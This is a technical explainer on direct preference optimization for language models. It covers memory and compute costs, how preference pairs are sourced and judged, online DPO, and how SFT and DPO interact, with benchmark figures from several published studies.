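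Wu and colleagues also tested a shortcut that reduces training time. At each step, the program picks one answer from each pair at random and computes gradients only for that one. The other answer still gets a forward pass, which is needed to compute the margin, and doubling the loss keeps the gradient correct on average. By the operation count, this should save about 25 percent, but it cut training time by 30 to 33 percent in three comparisons, for example from 188 to 128 minutes on Qwen3-4B. In each comparison, the average score on seven benchmarks fell by 0.25 to 0.45 points. That drop may be acceptable when searching for settings, but it is harder to justify in a final run that takes only a few hours.

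### Shrinking the logits

DPO needs log-probabilities only for the answer tokens, but simple code computes logits for the prompt and padding too. Wu and colleagues changed their code to apply the model's output layer only at answer positions. Peak memory fell from 23.6 to 14.7 GB, the implicit rewards were exactly the same, and the training step became slightly faster, so this change is worth making in any hand-written loop. Skipping a random 40 percent of the answer tokens as well saved only another 0.6 GB, which is a small saving for the training signal it discards.

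A fused loss kernel saves more memory by combining several operations in one GPU program, so that it doesn't have to write the large intermediate results to memory. For the DPO loss, the kernel can compute the logits for a small group of tokens, extract the numbers it needs, and discard the logits before starting the next group. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* says that Liger Kernel, a library of these kernels, can cut memory use by 60 percent and raise multi-GPU throughput by 20 percent. These are general figures, and the saving in a DPO run depends on the vocabulary size, batch size and sequence length.

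Developers who move from SFT to DPO in TRL may find that a batch that fit in memory during SFT needs far more than twice the memory for its logits. TRL's SFT trainer now computes its loss in groups of tokens by default, which typically reduces peak memory by about 30 percent, and by up to 50 percent for models with large vocabularies. This option is specific to the SFT trainer.

### Splitting the models across GPUs

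Sharding divides the weights, gradients and Adam state among several GPUs. On eight GPUs, the 112 GB for a 7B policy becomes 14 GB per GPU, and a sharded 16-bit reference adds 1.75 GB to each. A 70B model needs about 1,120 GB for the policy and 140 GB for the reference, or about 20 GB per GPU when both are sharded evenly over 64 GPUs.

Sharding the weights requires the GPUs to exchange them throughout every forward and backward pass, which slows training if the connections between the GPUs are slow. It also doesn't reduce the memory used by activations or logits, because each GPU still processes its own pairs.

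Because the reference model is frozen, it can be run in ways the policy can't. Besta and colleagues note that a frozen model can run in lower precision, be moved to CPU memory or run as a separate service. But lower precision makes the reference's log-probabilities differ slightly from the policy's, so the first loss may no longer be exactly 0.693.

Memory use needs to be tested again when a mixture-of-experts model moves from pretraining to DPO. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* warns that a batch size that fit in pretraining may not fit in DPO, because the combined length of the chosen and rejected sequences determines how many tokens go to the experts.

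### Which TRL options exclude each other

| TRL option | What it saves | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| `precompute_ref_log_probs` | The reference model | Doesn't work with Liger, `sync_ref_model` or streaming datasets |
| `use_liger_kernel` | Mainly the logits | Doesn't work with precomputed reference values, several losses at once or custom metrics |
| `peft_config` (LoRA) | Gradients, Adam state and the reference | Doesn't work with `sync_ref_model` unless there is a separate reference |
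| `padding_free` | Padding tokens | Needs FlashAttention 2 or 3 |
| `activation_offloading` | Activations, by moving them to CPU memory | Makes training slightly slower |

Users have to choose between Liger and precomputed reference values. With LoRA, Liger is better because there is no separate reference model to remove. Liger is also likely to save more memory in full training with large batches. In the example of a 7B model on eight GPUs, removing the reference model saves 1.75 GB per GPU, while one copy of the logits for TRL's default batch takes up to 8.4 GB. With one short pair per GPU, that copy takes about 1 GB, and precomputing may save as much memory as Liger or more.

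### What actual DPO runs cost

Lambert and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B with DPO for 10 hours on eight H100s and Tulu 3 70B for 19 hours on 64. The runs used 80 and 1,216 GPU-hours, which would cost about $160 and $2,400 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price the Olmo 3 developers used for their own estimate. The 70B model took 15 times as many GPU-hours as the 8B model, though it has under nine times as many parameters. The two models used different preference data, which may explain some of the gap, and the overhead of a larger cluster may explain some too.

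Finding good settings takes several runs, which multiplies the compute. Nine full runs at the 8B size would take 720 GPU-hours. Running all nine to 30 percent and then finishing only the best two would take about 330 GPU-hours.

At the other extreme, Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, ran DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B with a single 6 GB GPU. The model has about 490 million parameters, which would need 7.8 GB at 16 bytes each. Altaf froze the embedding table, used a version of Adam that stores its averages in 8 bits, and precomputed the reference values. By the same kind of arithmetic, the weights, gradients and optimizer state then need about 4 GB. The runs also used gradient checkpointing and a 512-token limit, and processed one pair at a time.

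Altaf kept the weights in 32-bit precision despite limited memory. In an earlier round of fine-tuning with 16-bit weights, rounding had erased so many updates that between 77 and 98 percent of the weights never changed.

One pass through about 10,000 pairs took between 3.6 and 8.6 hours, while three passes of SFT on 10,000 examples took 2.8 hours. DPO therefore took 4 to 10 times as long per example, well above the ratio of 2 that the formula gives with stored reference values. Sequence length probably explains much of the difference, since the SFT sequences averaged only about 175 tokens and the DPO sequences could be up to 512. But two DPO runs with the same pairs and settings, apart from swapped labels, took 6.7 and 8.6 hours, so running times on a small machine can evidently vary a good deal for reasons that an operation count doesn't account for.

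### Why reinforcement learning costs more

PPO normally uses four models: the policy, the reference, a reward model, and a critic, which is a second trained model that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. RLVR can work without most of these. The Olmo 3 developers removed the critic and the penalty for moving away from a reference. The table assumes that all models are the same size and that a program checks the answers in RLVR at negligible compute.

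| Method | Models | Operations per answer | Weights and training state at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | 6NL | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy, reference | 8NL | 126 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic, reference, reward model | 20NL | 252 GB |
| RLVR as in Olmo 3 | Policy | 8NL | 112 GB, plus copies for generating answers |

By this count, RLVR takes no more compute per answer than DPO. It takes much longer because the model generates answers one token at a time. For each token, the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory, and a 7B model has 14 GB of them. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second, so each token takes at least 4 milliseconds and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least 42 seconds. Training on the finished answer processes all its tokens in parallel and takes little more than a second.

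Generating many answers together narrows this gap, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them. But each answer still needs thousands of steps in sequence, and Besta and colleagues point out that adding GPUs can't remove the dependency between steps. DPO's training loop has no such sequence, and they describe DPO as "SFT-like, but not free".

Lambert and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on the same prompts while developing Tulu 3. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (multi-GPU servers), and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as many node-hours. PPO's average score was slightly lower, but they had barely tuned PPO and hadn't tuned its reward model at all, so the scores don't show which method is better. They chose DPO for preference training because it used much less compute.

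Olmo 3's developers estimate that generating answers during reinforcement learning took about 5 times as much compute as training for the 32B model and 14 times as much for the 7B model. They used 20 nodes for generation and 8 for training with the 32B model, and 7 for generation and 2 for training with the 7B model. In one representative run, training took 125 seconds of a 1,000-second step. The 7B run first took about 15 days, and a repeat with improved code reached similar performance in 6 days.

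The published durations for the 32B reasoning model allow a rough comparison of the stages:

| Stage | Duration and hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 | 977,000 |
| SFT, four learning rates | 36 hours on 256 GPUs each | 37,000 |
| DPO, one run | At most 18 hours on 64 GPUs | At most 1,200 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 5 days on 224 GPUs | 27,000 |
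| Further reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 | 21 days on 224 GPUs | 113,000 |

The DPO figure is an upper limit because the 18 hours covered a whole search over learning rates. Even so, the first period of reinforcement learning took more than 20 times as many GPU-hours as a DPO run, and the extension took more than 90 times as many.

Newer systems are larger but divide their hardware in a similar way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system with up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation, or about 4.5 generation GPUs per training GPU. The system's twelve production jobs ran more than 80 million attempts at tasks.

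The DPO figures cover only training, not the work of generating answers and deciding which is better. When the pairs come from the model's own answers, this work includes the same slow token-by-token generation. But the developer does it only once per dataset and can reuse the pairs in every later run.

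## Where do the preference pairs come from?

Before starting DPO, the developer has to find or build a suitable set of preference pairs. Building one means choosing prompts, sampling several answers to each, ranking the answers, filtering out bad pairs, and removing prompts that overlap with the benchmarks. People can do the ranking, but developers now often use another language model, called a judge.

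### How Tülu 3's developers built their pairs

Lambert and colleagues took prompts for Tülu 3 from its SFT data, from unused parts of the same sources, and from UltraFeedback. They also made new prompts by adding constraints, such as a word limit, to existing instructions.

In one dataset, four models picked at random from a pool of open and proprietary models answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer was picked at random from those with lower averages. If the averages were 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2, for example, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers could be 0.25, 1.5 or 2.5 points.

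The developers checked the training data for test questions by comparing only the prompts, since models often rewrite the answers in a dataset. A token in a test question counts as a match if it belongs to a run of eight tokens that also occurs in the training prompt. If more than half of the question's tokens match the same prompt, the two count as overlapping. This also catches maths problems copied with different numbers. Removing overlapping examples shrank one public maths dataset by 11.3 percent. UltraFeedback contained questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, so the developers used a version without them.

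The final set for the 8B model has 271,409 pairs. For 19,890 of these, the developers had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt to relax one of its constraints, then used an answer to the new prompt as the rejected answer to the original one.

### What the ranking costs

The other 251,519 pairs each needed four generated answers, about 1 million in total. GPT-4o rated each answer on four aspects, which makes about 4 million ratings. If one request covers all four answers for one aspect, that takes about 1 million requests.

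*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-4o's ratings cost about $10,000, or 4 cents per prompt. That is about 60 times the estimated cost of the DPO run.

Ratings from a cheaper model may work almost as well. Lambert and colleagues had five models rate the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then ran DPO on each set of ratings. The trained models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. GPT-4o's ratings led to the highest score, and those from the open model Llama 3.1 405B led to 57.2.

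Filtering the pairs can matter more than having many of them. In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect polarizing social media posts. They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives both classes equal weight. The SFT model scored 0.7795. DPO on 721 automatically built pairs lowered the score to 0.7637. After they removed duplicates and pairs with mismatched lengths, DPO on the remaining 330 pairs raised it to 0.7889.

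### New prompts and prompts reused from SFT

Developers can reuse SFT prompts for DPO, but new ones seem to work slightly better. Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts that the model had seen in SFT with unused prompts from the same datasets. The unused prompts gave a slightly higher average score, and the best mixture contained both kinds.

The number of different prompts matters more than the number of pairs. UltraFeedback has four answers to each of its 64,000 prompts, which allows six pairs per prompt. When Lambert and colleagues expanded the set to 383,000 pairs in this way, the average score stayed about the same and some benchmark scores fell slightly. Adding pairs with new prompts improved the results.

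A much smaller experiment on writing sonnets had a similar result. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* scored output by its similarity to real sonnets, and the SFT models got about 41.5. DPO added 0.19 points with prompts from SFT and 0.28 with unseen ones, while 325 pairs built from 65 prompts added nothing. But the unseen prompts came from keeping half of the sonnets out of SFT, and the final score was lower, at 41.74 against 41.94. With so little data, holding prompts back for DPO may weaken SFT more than it improves DPO.

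### Why it matters who wrote the answers

An answer is on-policy if the model about to be trained generated it. In a first DPO run, that model is the SFT checkpoint. Answers from other models are off-policy.

On-policy answers contain the model's own mistakes. If the checkpoint sometimes repeats a paragraph, using answers with that mistake as the rejected ones makes the repetition less likely. A rejected answer from another model may contain only mistakes that the checkpoint never makes, and lowering its probability then does little to improve the answers users see.

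A model can get better at ranking other models' answers without writing better ones itself. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes a DPO run on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference model, but the policy's win rate against the reference peaked and then fell. The win rate didn't fall this way in a reinforcement learning run, which scored the policy's current answers. The experiment didn't test DPO with on-policy pairs, so it is only indirect evidence that they would help.

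Lambert and colleagues compared three sets of preference pairs built from the same prompts. In the first, other models wrote both answers. In the second, an early SFT checkpoint of the 8B model wrote one answer in each pair. The third mixed both kinds of pairs. Including the checkpoint's answers raised the average score, but only 19,444 pairs in the final 8B set, or 7 percent, are on-policy.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar result for multilingual models. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own answers. With answers from the smaller aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often barely changed or fell slightly. aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers, so poor data quality alone doesn't explain the difference. But answers that help a 3B model may be too weak for a model three times as large.

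Pairs can also become outdated when a developer reruns SFT. Gupta and colleagues report that such "stale" pairs consistently hurt their later system, which was based on the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. The system scored 0.8097 after SFT and between 0.7986 and 0.8024 after DPO on four sets of stale pairs. DPO on 299 filtered pairs, with the same β of 0.1, gave 0.8127.

This is weak evidence for using on-policy data. The paper doesn't define "stale", and the stale pairs were also unfiltered, which the researchers consider the main problem. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, apparently wrote the answers in the better set for posts that the SFT checkpoint had misclassified. The differences are only about 0.01 on 1,452 test posts, so chance could explain them.

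### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues argue that a preference pair can help a model even if neither answer is better than what the model already writes, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in a useful way. They call this difference the delta.

The first test of the idea used bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated those answers. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but nothing in them indicated a limit. When the labels were swapped so that two headings were preferred to three, the average fell to 1.1.

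They then replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data but kept the same prompts and starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. One small model wrote all the chosen answers and a smaller model from the same family wrote all the rejected ones, with no judge ranking them. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's score after DPO |
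|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several models | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original, although the original included answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more and used GPT-4o as the judge. Generating the answers took about 6 percent as much compute as it did for the original.

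However, Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only on average. It scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 31.2 for Tülu's SFT checkpoint, so some of the gain may come from imitating a model that is better at maths. Imitation is less likely to explain the Llama result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7, slightly below Tülu's 76.0, yet DPO on Llama's pairs raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

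One likely reason is that the two halves of each DPO update pull in opposite directions, so the effects of faults that both answers share can largely cancel. Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. They showed that the difference between a more accurate teacher and a less accurate one points in a useful direction, even if both are worse than the student, and that in high dimensions most such pairs improve the student.

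Model size was also a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5 percent of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models as sources of chosen and rejected answers. Results improved as the average gap between the two answers' GPT-4o ratings grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The trained model was worse than its SFT checkpoint when the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones came from either the 32B or the 14B model. In both cases, training made the chosen and rejected answers less probable. The researchers suspect that this is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own.

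### How Olmo 3 combines contrast with a judge

Olmo 3 used a much wider gap between models, pairing answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. This also got around a shortage of open reasoning models, which were too few to form a pool like Tülu 3's for the Think models. Olmo 3 filtered the chosen answers, for example by removing those that mentioned other AI developers, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because their mistakes could add useful contrast.

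For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to rank answers from a pool of models. They compared several versions on a development checkpoint of the 7B model:

| Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the older OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a better judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
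| The same, with the worst-rated answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge did not improve results by themselves, probably because nearly all the answers were good, so the answers in each pair differed little in quality. Making the rejected answers worse fixed this. Combining the two kinds of pairs helped most, although about two thirds of the combination's lead over the unjudged pairs came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard.

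Large models tend to write longer answers, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was more than 560 tokens longer than the rejected one, so a model could learn to be wordy. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some maths scores after DPO, but the 7B model was better after reinforcement learning.

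### When one pair of models isn't enough

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found much worse results from pairing the answers of one larger and one smaller model. They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced the answers with such pairs. The original data raised the SFT checkpoint's average score by 4.80 points, while the replacements lowered it by 0.14 points on average across several model pairs. The original data also worked better for six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

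Their explanation is that the model learns to recognize who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. Someone who looks only at the bullet points can then pick out the chosen answer with probability

1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, a difference in style can reveal which answer was chosen. Suppose the first model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent. Picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, then identifies the chosen answer 75 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the same clue runs through the whole dataset. If a pool of models writes the answers and a judge ranks them, the model that uses more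 bullet points sometimes writes the rejected answer, which weakens the clue.

The data contained such clues. Qwen3 4B's answers were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82 percent of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in 55 percent of the original pairs. On maths problems, a classifier that saw only formatting perfectly separated the chosen and rejected answers of one model pair. Reward accuracy during training was much higher than with the original data, even though the benchmark results were worse.

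Curci and colleagues then drew answers from nine models and used benchmark scores to decide which answer to prefer. Compared with the average single pair, this improved the results for three of the four models they trained, but all four still did much worse than with the judged data.

### Weighing the evidence

The success of delta learning doesn't show that on-policy answers are unnecessary, because Geng and colleagues compared their pairs with Tülu 3's, which were mostly off-policy. Their result suggests that expensive off-policy pairs may not be worth the money, but a mostly on-policy set might have done better than either of these.

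A developer can also get both contrast and on-policy answers by pairing the model's own answers with a smaller model's. Geng and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B's answers as chosen and Llama 3.2 3B's as rejected. DPO raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the model had already been through full post-training.

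The conflict with Curci and colleagues is harder to explain. Pairs from two models worked well on SFT checkpoints with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but poorly on a 1B SFT checkpoint and on finished chat models of various sizes. The experiments also used different data, so it isn't clear which difference matters. If the budget allows, judged answers from several models, including the SFT checkpoint, are the safer choice. Pairs from a strong and a weak model cost little to add, and Olmo 3's results suggest that the two kinds of pairs complement each other.

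### Writing new pairs as the model changes

Even on-policy pairs become outdated during DPO, because training changes the model that generated them. Roitman warns that the model's answers can end up looking nothing like those in the training pairs.

One solution is to train in rounds. After a DPO run, the new checkpoint generates answers to new prompts, and people or a judge rank the answers. The next run starts from this checkpoint and normally uses it as the reference model. Lambert and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 as an example of the shift towards several rounds of post-training.

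Online DPO goes further and creates new pairs for every update. Only the beginning of the training loop changes:

```python
for prompts in prompt_loader:
    answers = generate(policy, prompts, n=4)    # from the current policy
    scores  = reward_model(prompts, answers)
    batch   = make_pairs(answers, scores)       # best answer over worst
    # then compute the DPO loss and update as before
```

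Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, used this method for a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss takes this uncertainty into account. If m is the margin of the first answer over the second, a loss of this kind is

loss = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

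With soft preference labels, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) = p, where m is the margin between the two answers' implicit rewards and p is the probability that the preferred answer is better. For p = 0.55, the best margin is only 0.2, and for p = 0.9 it is 2.2. The standard DPO loss is the case p = 1. When p is below 1, widening the margin past its best value raises the loss, so training doesn't keep widening the margin between two answers that are almost equally good.

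Online pairs are particularly useful against faults that appear only in the model's own output. For example, some models occasionally repeat text without end. The Ministral developers automatically reject any answer that does this, so training discourages it. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on a model for text and images, reports that endless answers fell to 3.8 percent after online DPO. The Ministral developers also found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or ordinary DPO, but they give no figures.

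Online DPO loses much of DPO's efficiency because it needs a reward model and has to generate answers throughout training. Training in rounds is more efficient because each round generates its answers in one batch.

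## Can supervised fine-tuning be skipped, shortened or merged with DPO?

SFT can often be much shorter than usual, but skipping it tends to produce a much weaker model. Developers can also combine SFT and DPO by adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss, training a base model on one combined loss, or alternating between SFT and DPO updates.

### What DPO has trouble teaching a base model

Suppose a base model answers maths questions with a bare number, and the developer wants it to reason step by step. In a typical preference pair, both answers show step-by-step reasoning, but only the chosen one has the right result. DPO's effects on this shared format largely cancel. Neither answer is a bare number, so the loss doesn't directly discourage that format either. SFT on the chosen answer does teach step-by-step reasoning, because it raises the probability of every token in that answer.

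Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, call this the cold-start problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples of grade-school maths, using 10 percent, 1 percent or none of them for SFT and the rest for DPO, and read 50 of the answers by hand. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the system prompt asked for steps. DPO alone produced some step-by-step answers, but it didn't teach the model the exact format or improve its accuracy much. Using 1,000 examples for SFT fixed the format, and the researchers report a gain of 15 to 20 percent on benchmarks like GSM8K from such a small share of SFT.

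Lowering β helped the DPO-only model slightly because it could then move further from a reference that rarely reasons in steps. The problem was milder in tasks that depend on style. With enough pairs, the larger models learned to summarize and follow instructions through DPO alone, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all.

### Chat and tool use without SFT

The best-known test on open-ended chat comes from *Zephyr* (2023), which describes an early model that made DPO popular. The paper compares four ways of training the base model Mistral 7B. The SFT data was UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 generated dialogues, and the preference data was UltraFeedback. GPT-4 was the judge on both MT-Bench, which gives a score from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, which gives a win rate against an older OpenAI model.

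| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The DPO-only model was by far the worst. It also wasn't trained on the UltraChat dialogues, so having less data may explain part of the gap. But that is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap is so large and UltraFeedback is also a large dataset.

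*DiaTool-DPO* (2025) found a similar result in Korean dialogues where a model has to call tools, ask for missing details or decline a request. Without SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model did much worse on every measure except asking for missing details, and a 3.1-billion-parameter model did badly on all of them.

### When skipping SFT costs little: the GPT-2 experiment

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* is the main counterexample. It trained the smallest GPT-2 on about 283,000 examples to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Each preference pair used the correct label as the preferred answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one. The table gives the best accuracy each strategy reached on 40,430 development examples.

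| Strategy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Finishing SFT before DPO gave the best result, but it beat SFT alone by only 0.18 points, or about 73 examples. The researchers ran each strategy once, so they don't treat the differences as statistically significant. They also used the same examples to pick the best epoch and to compare the strategies.

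DPO worked without SFT here because the pairs contain the same information as the labels. If the model gives probability p to the correct label and 1 − p to the incorrect one, and z = log p − log(1 − p), then the SFT loss, −log p, equals −log σ(z). The DPO loss printed in the paper leaves out the reference model, so it is −log σ(βz), which would equal the SFT loss if β were 1. The experiments used β = 0.2, so if the code follows the printed formula, "DPO only" was supervised classification with a rescaled score. Standard DPO would subtract the reference model's z before multiplying by β, but the pairs would still contain no information beyond the labels.

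The result therefore provides little evidence about chat, where a model chooses among countless possible answers and a pair covers only two of them. It suggests that SFT is unnecessary for a classification task in which the pair contains every possible answer.

### LoRA or full fine-tuning

The same experiment compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. At rank 8, the best LoRA setting, the results were:

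| | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.87% | 90.05% |
| LoRA | 87.70% | 88.48% |

Full fine-tuning was better by 2.2 points after SFT and 1.6 points after DPO, a bigger difference than using DPO made. The amount of data mattered even more. In separate runs, cutting the training set from 283,000 examples to 28,300 lowered accuracy from 88.7 to 83.9 percent, even with more epochs on the smaller set.

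After three epochs of SFT, LoRA reached 85.7 percent at rank 4, 86.3 at rank 8 and 85.2 at rank 16, compared with 89.2 for full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that rank 16 scored lowest because its extra parameters hadn't had enough updates. The scaling may also have contributed. LoRA multiplies its added matrices by α/r, where r is the rank, and the researchers kept α at 16, so the multiplier fell from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16.

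LoRA didn't shorten training either, because the model was small enough that memory wasn't a constraint on an H100. These results don't transfer easily to a model with billions of parameters, which may need LoRA to run DPO on the available hardware. But if the hardware can fit both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the results are a reason to compare them on the actual task.

### How much SFT is enough

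In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran SFT on Llama 3.1 8B with seven shares of the UltraChat dialogues, from 1 to 100 percent, then applied DPO and seven related methods to each checkpoint and to the base model. With 5 to 10 percent of the SFT data, roughly 10,000 to 21,000 dialogues, most methods reached at least 95 percent of the AlpacaEval 2 score they got with the full dataset. Below 5 percent, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better than most of the others.

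AlpacaEval 2 mainly measures how helpful and well presented a model's chat responses are. A model can learn to write such responses from relatively few dialogues, but SFT datasets like Olmo 3's also teach mathematics, code and long reasoning. A chat benchmark wouldn't show how much worse a model is at these when SFT is shortened.

Raghavendra and colleagues split totals of up to 20,000 training examples per task between SFT and DPO. SFT alone did best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but with more, the best results generally came from making most of them preference pairs. For summarization, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The researchers trained models of at most 8 billion parameters with LoRA, one task at a time, so a general assistant may need a larger share of SFT.

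Leaving out SFT saves little money when a model writes the data. Using GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each SFT answer in maths and $0.0011 for each preference annotation. At that price, the 1,000 SFT examples that solved the cold-start problem would cost about $2.30.

SFT can also go on too long. Zephyr's best model had one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. When its developers ran SFT for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse. They don't explain why, but the result is a good reason to keep checkpoints from several points in SFT and try DPO on earlier ones as well as the last.

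A base model that was trained on many instructions during midtraining, as Olmo 3 was, should need less SFT to learn the chat format. A developer can check this with little compute by sampling answers from the base model with the intended chat template. If the answers rarely have the right format, the model isn't ready for DPO.

### Adding the SFT loss to DPO

To counter DPO's tendency to make chosen answers less probable, developers can add the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer:

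loss = DPO loss − α · log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w|

Here α sets the weight of the added term, and |y_w| is again the answer's length in tokens. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe two methods from the same period as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that also combine a ranking loss with a cross-entropy term on a good answer.

The policy already computes the log-probability of the chosen answer, so the extra term needs no further pass through the model. In the training loop given earlier, it takes two new lines and a change to the loss:

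```python
lengths = batch.mask[:, 1:].sum(-1)            # answer tokens only
nll = -(pi / lengths).chunk(2)[0].mean()       # the chosen half
loss = -logsigmoid(margin).mean() + alpha * nll
```

In TRL, Roitman gives the equivalent settings as `loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"]` and `loss_weights=[1.0, 1.0]`.

The strongest evidence for the extra term comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started with Llama 2 70B Chat and sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. For each problem, they made ten pairs, each with a chosen solution whose final answer was right and a rejected one whose final answer was wrong. They used β = 0.1 and α = 1.

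| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the SFT loss | 73.1% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO with the SFT loss | 73.1% |

With standard DPO, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training, and it fell further when the model had first gone through SFT on them. With the extra term, it rose. SFT alone made both the chosen and the rejected solutions more probable, since they resemble each other.

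An extra SFT stage on the chosen solutions gave no improvement over the combined loss alone. However, the starting model had already been through SFT and RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show that the combined loss can replace SFT on a base model. Repeating the whole procedure with new solutions from the updated model raised accuracy to 78.0, 81.1 and then 81.6 percent. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8 percent, so most of the second round's gain came from updating the model.

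How much the SFT term matters depends on the pair. For a small change in the log-probability of the chosen answer, DPO pushes upwards with strength β · σ(−margin), and the SFT term with strength α/|y_w|. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, this gives:

| Margin | Tokens in the chosen answer | Push from DPO | Push from the SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.038 | 0.0025 |

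DPO's gradient shrinks once the model has learned a preference, but the SFT term's gradient with respect to the summed log-probability stays constant. The combined loss therefore behaves more like SFT late in training, especially on short answers. On long answers, an α of 1 may have little effect early in training.

The term also brings back SFT's main limitation, that the model imitates the chosen answers whether or not they are better than its own. Pang and colleagues used answers known to be correct, nearly all of them from the model itself. Imitating answers from other models can be harmful. Zephyr got worse after further SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers, and Olmo 3 got worse after further SFT on another model's reasoning. When pairs are useful because of the contrast between two imperfect answers, plain DPO is the better starting point.

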